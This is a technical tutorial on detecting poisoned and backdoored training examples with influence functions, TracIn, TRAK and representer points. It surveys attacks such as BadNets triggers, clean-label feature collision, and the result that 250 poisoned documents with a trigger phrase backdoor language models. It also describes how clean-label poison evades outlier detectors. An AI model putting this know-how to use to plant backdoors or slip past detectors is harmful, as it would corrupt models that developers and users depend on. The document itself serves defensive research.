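# Detecting Poisoned or Backdoored Training Examples with Influence Functions, Loss Trajectories and Randomized Trigger Tests

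## Poisoned examples, backdoors and what a detector has to work with

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training examples. An attacker can do this without access to the finished model by getting altered examples into the training data, which is often not hard. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe how developers collect data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where anyone can post altered examples for the collecting software to pick up.

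Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, which a routine accuracy test will usually show, but targeted poisoning leaves the model accurate on almost everything except the inputs the attacker chose. Three families of methods try to find the poisoned examples, or at least expose their effect. The first estimates how much each training example contributed to a bad output (the example's influence score). The second tracks each example's loss, which measures how badly the model fits it, during training. The third randomly alters inputs to see whether a hidden feature controls the model's answer.

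### A bright pixel in the corner

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what became the standard example of a backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They copied a random share of the training images in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They brightened one pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy and changed its label to a digit they had chosen. Then they added the copies to the original training set and trained an ordinary network on the combined set.

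Each altered copy is a poisoned example. The bright pixel is the trigger, and the digit the attacker wants the network to output is the target class. The backdoor is the behavior the network learns from the poisoned examples, which is to output the target class whenever the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

The attack works because the poisoned examples have wrong labels. A picture of a 7 with the label 2 conflicts with the clean examples in the training set, and the only feature that predicts its label is the pixel in the corner. That feature is also very easy to learn, so the network comes to rely on it.

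Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on unpoisoned data. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, was at least 99.91%.

The attacker's aim has two parts, which Gu and colleagues write down as conditions on the poisoned model $F_{\text{adv}}$:

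$$\text{accuracy}(F_{\text{adv}}, D_{\text{valid}}) \ge a^*$$

$$\arg\max F_{\text{adv}}(x) \ne \arg\max F^*(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that carries the trigger}$$

Here $D_{\text{valid}}$ is the set of held-out examples the user checks the model on, $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept, $F^*$ is the model that honest training would have produced, and $\arg\max$ gives the class with the highest probability. The held-out examples contain no triggers, so a good score on them is no evidence against a backdoor.

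The same method also worked on a physical sign. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues poisoned a US traffic sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger. The detector's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned version, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

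### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is the list of assumptions about what an attacker knows and controls. *BadNets* makes the strong assumption that the attacker runs the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples. The attack was tested on a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images. Around 50 poisoned images were enough to make a pattern work as a trigger more than 90% of the time. When the trigger was a single photograph rather than a reusable pattern, five poisoned images were enough.

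Backdooring a language model takes no more than this, and the poisoned share of the training data can be far smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and the resulting backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

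All of these attacks on images use wrong labels, which a person can spot by looking at the poisoned pictures. A clean-label attack removes that clue because the attacker alters the inputs but leaves every label correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks that change labels "dirty-label" and treats the choice between the two kinds as a strong influence on which defences remain viable.

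Simply stamping the patch on correctly labelled pictures does not work. A network that can already recognise a cat has no reason to look at the patch on it, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three ways in which attackers have got round this:

- They use a strong trigger pattern designed for the purpose, such as a faint ramp or wave of brightness across the whole image.
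- They suppress the features that would normally identify the picture, so that the network has to fall back on the trigger.
- They use feature collision, which means altering a correctly labelled picture until the network's internal representation of it lies close to that of something else.

Feature collision has a compact formula. Goldblum and colleagues give the original version, in which $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into internal features, $x_b$ is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants as the answer, and $x_t$ is the test picture that the model should get wrong:

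$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the network's representation of the poisoned picture $x_p$ towards that of $x_t$. The second keeps $x_p$ looking like $x_b$ to a person, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Once enough of these correctly labelled pictures lie near $x_t$ in the network's representation, the model assigns that region, including $x_t$, to their class.

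That version of the attack involves no trigger. The attacker picks one test input in advance, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that this input needs no alteration at test time. By the definitions above, this is poisoning without a backdoor, so a defender who searches for a trigger will find nothing. A reusable trigger lets the attacker target any number of inputs, but each use gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

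*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label backdoors generally require a higher share of poisoned examples and still have a lower success rate, but *Narcissus* (2022) describes one whose poisoned examples make up just 0.05% of the training set. Clean-label attacks can also defeat a detector designed for mislabeled examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of its clean-label attack against a detector that looks for outliers among the network's internal representations of each class. The experimenters gave the detector the class to search and let it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned, yet for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images.

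### What the defender holds

Defenders also differ in what they have to work with. A company that trained its own model has the training data and perhaps some checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. Someone who downloaded a model has only the final parameters. Either may also have a few clean examples from a trusted source, and either may have seen the model do something wrong. A test input paired with the bad output it produced is called the query, and the defender wants to know what in the training data caused that output.

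| | Training data | Model | Trusted clean examples | Observed bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Yes | Final model; some versions need checkpoints | No | Yes, as the query |
| Loss trajectories | Yes | Losses recorded during training, or checkpoints to recompute them | No | No |
| Random alteration of inputs | Only to screen the training set | Final model | Usually a few | No, but some tests need a suspect input |

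Influence methods require the most information and give the most specific results. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, distinguish estimators that use only the final parameters from those that add up effects over saved checkpoints. The hardest requirement to meet is usually the query, the test input for which influence is estimated. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, argue that a defender needs at least one affected test input, since without it they would hardly know that anything was wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd don't require a known affected input. Their defender starts with a list of test inputs of concern and checks each for an abnormal pattern of influence.

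For the other two families, *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, tabulates what each defence takes as input. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which uses training losses, takes only the poisoned dataset, but the defender must also control the training run, so it can't help someone who downloaded the model. STRIP, which blends a suspect input with other images and examines the predictions, needs the model and some clean data. It needs the training set only if the defender wants to screen that too.

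### Why rare poison makes precision hard

A detector's true positive rate is the share of all poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

When poisoned examples are rare, a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of clean examples can still be wrong about most of what it flags. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Li and colleagues use a training set of 50,000 images, 125 of them poisoned. If a detector caught all 125 and wrongly flagged 1% of the 49,875 clean images, it would flag about 499 clean images. Only 125 of its roughly 624 flags would be correct, a precision of 20%.

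In general, if $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the training set, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.25\%$ there are 399 clean images for each poisoned one, so the false positive rate applies to 399 times as many images as the detection rate does. The detector would have to lower its false positive rate to 0.25% for half of its flags to be correct, and to about 0.03% for nine in ten to be correct.

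Most detectors give each example a score and flag those above a threshold, so all of these figures depend on the threshold. Two curves summarize performance across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. Random guessing gives an area under this curve roughly equal to the poisoned share, which is 0.0025 in the example.

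When poisoned examples are rare, the ROC curve can make a detector look much better than it is. In one of their tests with 125 poisoned images, Li and colleagues report a true positive rate of 100% and an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for their own method. Its precision was only 2.9%, so it flagged roughly 4,300 images. A rival method that clusters the network's activations also caught all 125, but at a precision of 0.6%, so it must have flagged some 20,000 images, or about two fifths of the training set. Li and colleagues describe the area under the ROC curve as a trade-off between true positive rate and precision, but that description fits the precision-recall curve better. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the area under the precision-recall curve because it is more informative about false positives when so few examples are poisoned.

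False positives are a much bigger problem at the scale of language models. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, the 260 billion training tokens of their largest model come to some 155 million documents. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then flag about 1.5 million clean documents, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

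The harm from low precision depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Discarding 499 clean images out of 50,000 does little harm. Inspecting 624 images by hand is tedious but possible, but accusing 624 contributors of sabotage would be indefensible.

### Removing the suspects and training again

A high score only makes an example suspect. To settle whether the flagged examples are poisoned, one can delete them, train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and measure the attack success rate again.

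*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports a successful use of the outlier search mentioned above on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. In one case with 250 poisoned images, the model put 98.6% of triggered test images in the target class. After removing the flagged images and retraining, the figure was 8.3%. The right comparison is 8.0%, the rate at which a model trained on clean data made the same mistake on those images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

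The effect of incomplete removal is harder to predict. In another of their cases, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained in the training set, and the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Yet Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting a random half of the poisoned examples failed to eliminate a simple patch backdoor. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise found that, for a significant number of attacks, cleaning the training set with either of two well-known detectors left the retrained model as vulnerable as it would have been with no defence. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, a permissive detection threshold deletes so much clean data that the model's performance suffers, while a strict one leaves enough poison for the attack to succeed.

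Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack on a single test image. Its poisoned images push the model, at each training step, in a direction that also makes it misclassify that test image. Li and colleagues planted 500 of them in CIFAR-10, and their detector caught only 19.4%, or about 97. Removing everything the detector flagged cut the attack success rate to 0%, while removing the other 403 poisoned images and leaving those 97 in place kept it at 100%. So despite its low true positive rate, the detector had found the images that made the attack work, and the rest of the poison had no effect. The detector's flags also removed many clean images, so the two tests are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

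A successful retraining test is thus evidence that the attack fails without the flagged set as a whole, but it does not show that any particular flagged example was poisoned. The defender also needs triggered inputs to measure an attack success rate. Someone who has seen one bad output and does not know the trigger can only check whether that output changes. It could change by chance, because two training runs on identical data can disagree about a borderline input. In an experiment on ordinary data, Hammoudeh and Lowd addressed this problem by training 20 models after each removal and comparing the results with those from removing randomly chosen examples. The same control is sensible when testing for poison.

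Training further on clean data takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but it is a weaker test. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training alone slowly weakens a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A falling attack success rate would therefore be weak evidence about which examples caused the backdoor. Retraining from scratch is easy for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it means repeating the pretraining run.

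## How influence functions trace a bad output to training examples

A defender can also run the retraining test on a single training example. The resulting change in the query's loss is the example's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every image in a training set of 50,000 takes 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates all these effects from one trained model, using derivatives instead of retraining.

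Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points with too much effect on a fitted model, usually in very small datasets. Koh and Liang extended them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Giving one example slightly more weight

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples:

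$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

If we give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, so deleting an example is a special case of reweighting it.

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters) is zero:

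$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. When $\epsilon$ is small, so is $\Delta$, and each gradient at the new parameters is roughly its old value plus the curvature times $\Delta$:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0$$

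Here $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. The product of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ is tiny compared with the other terms, so Koh and Liang drop it. That leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, or

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

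The last step is the chain rule. The loss on a query $z_q$ changes by the query's own gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$I(z, z_q) = -\nabla L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost term, the training example's gradient, gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian then shrinks that push in directions where moving would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it in directions where the loss would rise slowly. Finally, the query's gradient converts the movement into a change in the query's loss.

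A negative value means that extra weight on the example lowers the query's loss, so the example supports the output in the query. Deleting the example has the opposite effect and changes the loss by about $-I/n$. The sign also depends on the label in the query. If a defender pairs a triggered image with the wrong label that the model gave it, the poisoned examples should have strongly negative values, because they made that label likely. If the defender uses the correct label, the same examples should have positive values. Many later methods flip the sign so that a positive score means support.

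The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- The average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so that $H$ has an inverse.
- Training has reached that minimum. Otherwise $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero.
- The change in weight is small enough for a straight-line approximation to hold.

### Ten numbers, one of them an outlier

Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $L(x,\theta) = 0.5(\theta - x)^2$. The training set has nine examples at 0 and one at 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 1$. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H = 1$.

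The outlier's gradient is $1 - 10 = -9$, so the derivative of the parameter with respect to the outlier's weight is $9$. Deleting one of the ten examples sets $\epsilon = -0.1$, which gives a predicted change of $-0.9$. The true change is $-1$, because the mean of the nine remaining examples is 0.

For a query at 0, the query's gradient is $1 - 0 = 1$ and the outlier's influence is $-(1)(1)(-9) = 9$. The formula predicts that deleting the outlier will change the query's loss by $-0.9$. The actual change is $-0.5$, from 0.5 to 0.

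The error in the parameter comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Keeping it would replace $H = 1$ with $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, which gives the exact change of $-0.9/0.9 = -1$. This error is usually small in a large training set, because each example has a weight of only $1/n$. The error in the loss comes from approximating a curved loss with a straight line. The slope of the query's loss is 1 at $\theta = 1$ but falls to 0 as $\theta$ approaches 0. The formula uses the slope of 1 throughout, so it predicts a loss of $-0.4$, even though a squared loss can't be negative.

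Computing the query's loss at the predicted parameter value, 0.1, would give a change of $-0.495$, which is almost right. On a large model, though, this would require computing a separate set of changed parameters for every training example.

These errors don't change the ranking. The formula predicts that deleting one of the zeros will raise the query's loss by 0.1, and the actual increase is about 0.12. The predicted effect of deleting the outlier is nine times as large and has the opposite sign.

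A defender tracing a bad output corresponds to a query at 10. The outlier's influence is now $-81$, so the formula predicts that deleting the outlier will raise the query's loss by 8.1. The true rise is 9.5, from 40.5 to 50. The sign has flipped because the query now has the same value as the outlier, just as the defender's query has the attacker's label.

### What Koh and Liang showed in 2017

Koh and Liang first checked the formula against real deletions. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, to recognise the ten MNIST digits. They then chose a misclassified test image and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They retrained the model 500 times, leaving out one of those training images each time. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

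Koh and Liang also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by deleting each image and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, rather than from scratch. This made the test easier, because the model stayed close to its existing parameters, where the approximation is most likely to hold.

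"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (Koh and Liang, 2017) includes a case study close to the defender's problem. The researchers started with records of 20,000 diabetic patients, only 24 of them children, and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. A logistic regression trained on the modified data to predict readmission misclassified many children in the test set. The researchers then computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one of those misclassified children. The four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

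In another study, they flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. They had no particular bad output to trace, so they scored each email by its influence on its own loss. A simulated reviewer who checked the highest-scoring emails first found the flipped labels faster than one who started with the highest losses or picked emails at random.

An attacker can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence formula with respect to a training image's pixels to find the change that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. Their model separated dogs from fish and had 1,800 training images. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, retraining only the top layer and using the rest of the network as a fixed feature extractor. An invisible change to one training image flipped the prediction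 for 335 of the 591 test images (57%). Changing two training images per test image flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

Apart from the small convolutional network, all these results come from logistic regression or from a network with all but its last layer frozen. The convexity assumption holds in both cases.

### Damping and the trouble with deep networks

A deep network trained in the ordinary way violates the assumptions. Many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so in some directions the loss is flat and $H$ has no inverse. Developers usually stop training before convergence, which can leave directions in which the loss curves downwards. The usual fix is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for their network.

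They also argued that the scores might stay useful away from a minimum. A single optimization step that uses the curvature has two parts when it starts from such a point. One part follows the gradient left over from training and is the same whichever example receives extra weight. The influence formula captures the other part, which depends on the example, so comparisons between examples can still make sense.

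Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a more precise account, based on earlier work, of what the damped formula estimates. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The formula approximates the effect of changing $\epsilon$ in a new minimization problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

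The term $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training example $i$ has moved from its output at $\theta^s$. When $\epsilon$ is positive, the solution fits $z$ better while staying close to the trained model in both its outputs and its parameters. The resulting change in the parameters, per unit of $\epsilon$, is

$$-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta^s)$$

where $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is the curvature that the loss would have if the network's outputs depended linearly on its parameters. For the usual losses it has no downward-curving directions, so adding $\lambda$ guarantees an inverse.

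On this account, the score describes a small adjustment to the finished model rather than a model trained without the example. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes such as a large-scale rearrangement of a network's internal representations during training. If a backdoor formed through such a change, scores from the final model might be of little use for identifying the examples that started it.

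The leave-one-out effect is itself an unreliable target for deep networks. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on the same 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones, changing only the random starting parameters. The images' leave-one-out effects had an average correlation of 0.04 between two runs. About 19% of the images in one run's top tenth were also in the other's, compared with 10% expected by chance. Influence functions had a correlation of 0.02, even with the inverse Hessian computed exactly.

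Some of this instability probably arises because any one ordinary digit among a thousand has little effect, so the results may overstate it for examples planted to have a strong effect. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several training runs.

Redundancy is another problem with single deletions, especially for poisoning. If an attacker plants 250 near-copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing because the other 249 still produce the bad output. A defender can add up a group's influence scores to predict the effect of deleting the whole group, but the sum relies on the straight-line approximation, which tends to be less accurate for larger changes.

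### Computing the inverse Hessian's effect

For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries. A digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with 57.6 billion entries. With $n$ training examples, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations.

Two shortcuts avoid this. The defender can compute $s = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_q)$ once for each query and then take its dot product with every training example's gradient. Automatic differentiation can also multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

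LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) uses such products to build up the inverse step by step. To approximate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, it starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of the curvature from a small random batch of training examples, and the scale factor $\alpha$ keeps the sequence from blowing up. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to the answer.

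With one parameter, a total curvature of 0.5, $v = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2, which is $1/0.5$. With a curvature of 0.01, the answer is 100, but the sequence reaches only about 64 after 100 steps. The sequence converges slowly in flat directions, and deep networks have many of them. A larger $\lambda$ speeds up convergence but also changes the answer. In the second example, adding 0.01 to $\lambda$ would halve the answer to 50.

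Koh and Liang got accurate influence estimates for their MNIST logistic regression by averaging ten LiSSA runs of 5,000 steps each. Grosse and colleagues note that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, that each step needs at least as much compute as a gradient, and that every new query needs its own run.

EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) replaces the repeated steps with a compact approximation of $G$, which the defender fits once and reuses. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has its own block of curvature. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If those two are statistically independent, the whole block factors into two much smaller matrices:

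$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S$$

Here $A$ holds the average products of pairs of inputs, $S$ holds the same for the output gradients, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature block has about a trillion entries, but $A$ and $S$ together have about two million. Inverting the block only requires inverting $A$ and $S$.

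The independence assumption is crude, and the "eigenvalue-corrected" part of the method repairs some of the damage. It takes the principal directions of curvature from $A$ and $S$ but measures the amount of curvature along each one directly from sampled gradients:

$$G_\ell \approx (Q_A \otimes Q_S)\,\Lambda\,(Q_A \otimes Q_S)^\top$$

The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the measured curvatures. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $\Lambda$.

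Grosse and colleagues report that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, and they applied it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They measured accuracy against the adjusted-model problem described above rather than by retraining models without the examples. They covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers.

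After the researchers had dealt with the inverse, the largest remaining computation was the gradient for every candidate training sequence. They reduced it by using each gradient for dozens of queries and, in some experiments, by considering only sequences that shared distinctive words with the query. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data.

### Random projections in TRAK

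TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) shrinks the gradients themselves. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, build the method in five steps:

1. Approximate the network near its final parameters by a linear function of those parameters. The output is $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of an example's label. Training then looks like logistic regression with each example's gradient $\nabla f$ as its input.
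2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it from millions or billions of numbers to $k$ numbers. Call the result $\phi$. With high probability, random projection roughly preserves dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
4. Repeat for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
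5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

For a single model, training example $i$ gets the score

$$\tau_i = \phi(z_q)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the table of all compressed training gradients. This is a damping-free influence function in $k$ dimensions, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ standing in for the Hessian, and a positive score means support for the query's label. The leave-one-out formula in step 3 originally had a denominator that corrects for the deleted example's own contribution to the curvature, like the 0.9 in the ten-number example. Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference.

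"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" tested its scoring method, TRAK, by training five models on each of 100 random halves of a training set. For each half, the TRAK scores of its examples were added up to predict the models' output on a test input. The test measured how closely the ranking of the halves by predicted output matched their ranking by actual output. TRAK performed about as well as a method that trains thousands of models and fits the scores by regression, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Ordinary influence functions and TracIn, a method based on saved checkpoints, did much worse.

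This test is demanding and uses real retraining, but it deletes half the data at random, whereas a defender wants to pick out a few hundred planted examples. A method could be good at one task and mediocre at the other.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found in experiments that the linear approximation alone recovered roughly 75% to 80% of the most influential training examples, and that a small projection dimension $k$ reduced accuracy further. TRAK correctly identified the single most supportive example in 68% of cases with $k = 1{,}350$, 44% with $k = 900$ and 26% with $k = 450$.

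### Dropping the Hessian and following the training run

The option that needs the least compute is to leave out the Hessian and take the dot product of the two gradients, which Karthikeyan and Søgaard call Grad-Dot. It needs one gradient per example and no inverse. But it doesn't account for how the rest of the training set limits the effect of a change. Koh and Liang show that this can give misleading results, using a logistic regression trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s that looked very different from the test image.

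Plain dot products also favour examples with large gradients, usually those the model fits badly, which is why some methods rescale the gradients first.

TracIn also uses gradient dot products, but for a different reason. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with a training run that processes one example at a time. Each step changes the query's loss a little, and TracIn attributes that change to the example used in the step. An example's influence is the total reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that used it. The influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the query's loss before training minus its loss after training.

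This ideal version would require knowing the query in advance and measuring its loss after every step. Nor do developers train on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, says would be far too slow. The practical version starts from a single step of gradient descent, which moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the reduction in the query's loss is therefore about

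$$\eta\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

In their experiments on MNIST, the correlation between this approximation and the true change at each step was 0.978. When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each one gets credit for its own dot product divided by $b$. Finally, instead of replaying every step, TracInCP (the CP stands for checkpoints) adds up the dot products at $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

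$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i)$$

A positive score means the example lowered the query's loss. In the ten-number example, a checkpoint at $\theta = 1$ gives the outlier a score of $-9\eta$ for a query at 0. Because $H$ is 1, this agrees with the influence function's $+9$ after reversing the sign convention.

TracIn does not require convexity or convergence, and it does not predict the effect of deleting an example. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the training set contains near-copies, because each copy can get credit for its contribution even if deleting any one of them would change nothing. This is useful for tracing poison, but the score depends on which checkpoints the defender has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that using only selected checkpoints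 can reduce accuracy.

Late checkpoints add little to the influence scores because gradients are tiny once the model fits its data. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the erratic first steps.

The researchers compared TracInCP, influence functions and representer points on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to the wrong label that a clean model found most plausible. They ranked the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the same portion of the other two rankings contained less than half. For both TracInCP and influence functions, the researchers used only the last layer's parameters.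 The test has no query output to trace, and the mislabeled images contain no trigger, so it is better evidence for finding labeling errors than for tracing a backdoor.

### Splitting a prediction into contributions

The representer-point method splits a prediction into a sum with one term for each training example (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*). It does not estimate what would happen without an example.

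They treat everything below the last layer as a fixed function that turns an input into a feature vector $f$. The last layer multiplies $f$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score for each class. Suppose training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on large weights. Where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero, the penalty's gradient must exactly balance the average gradient of the losses:

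$$2\lambda W = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial W}$$

Each gradient on the right is the derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores, multiplied by the example's features $f_i^\top$. Dividing by $2\lambda$ and multiplying by the query's features $f_q$ gives

$$W f_q = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_q, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial (W f_i)}$$

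A training example contributes a lot to a class score if its features resemble the query's and its $\alpha_i$ is large for that class. Positive terms raise the score and negative ones lower it. The sum is exact if the gradient is zero at $W$. To meet this condition with an already trained network, Yeh and colleagues retrain its last layer, with the penalty included, to reproduce the network's original outputs. On CIFAR-10, the retrained outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals.

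Influence functions were used to trace a recurring error in an animal classifier. The classifier mislabeled 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most strongly lowered the antelope score. Each showed an antelope alongside a larger animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labeled as the other animal.

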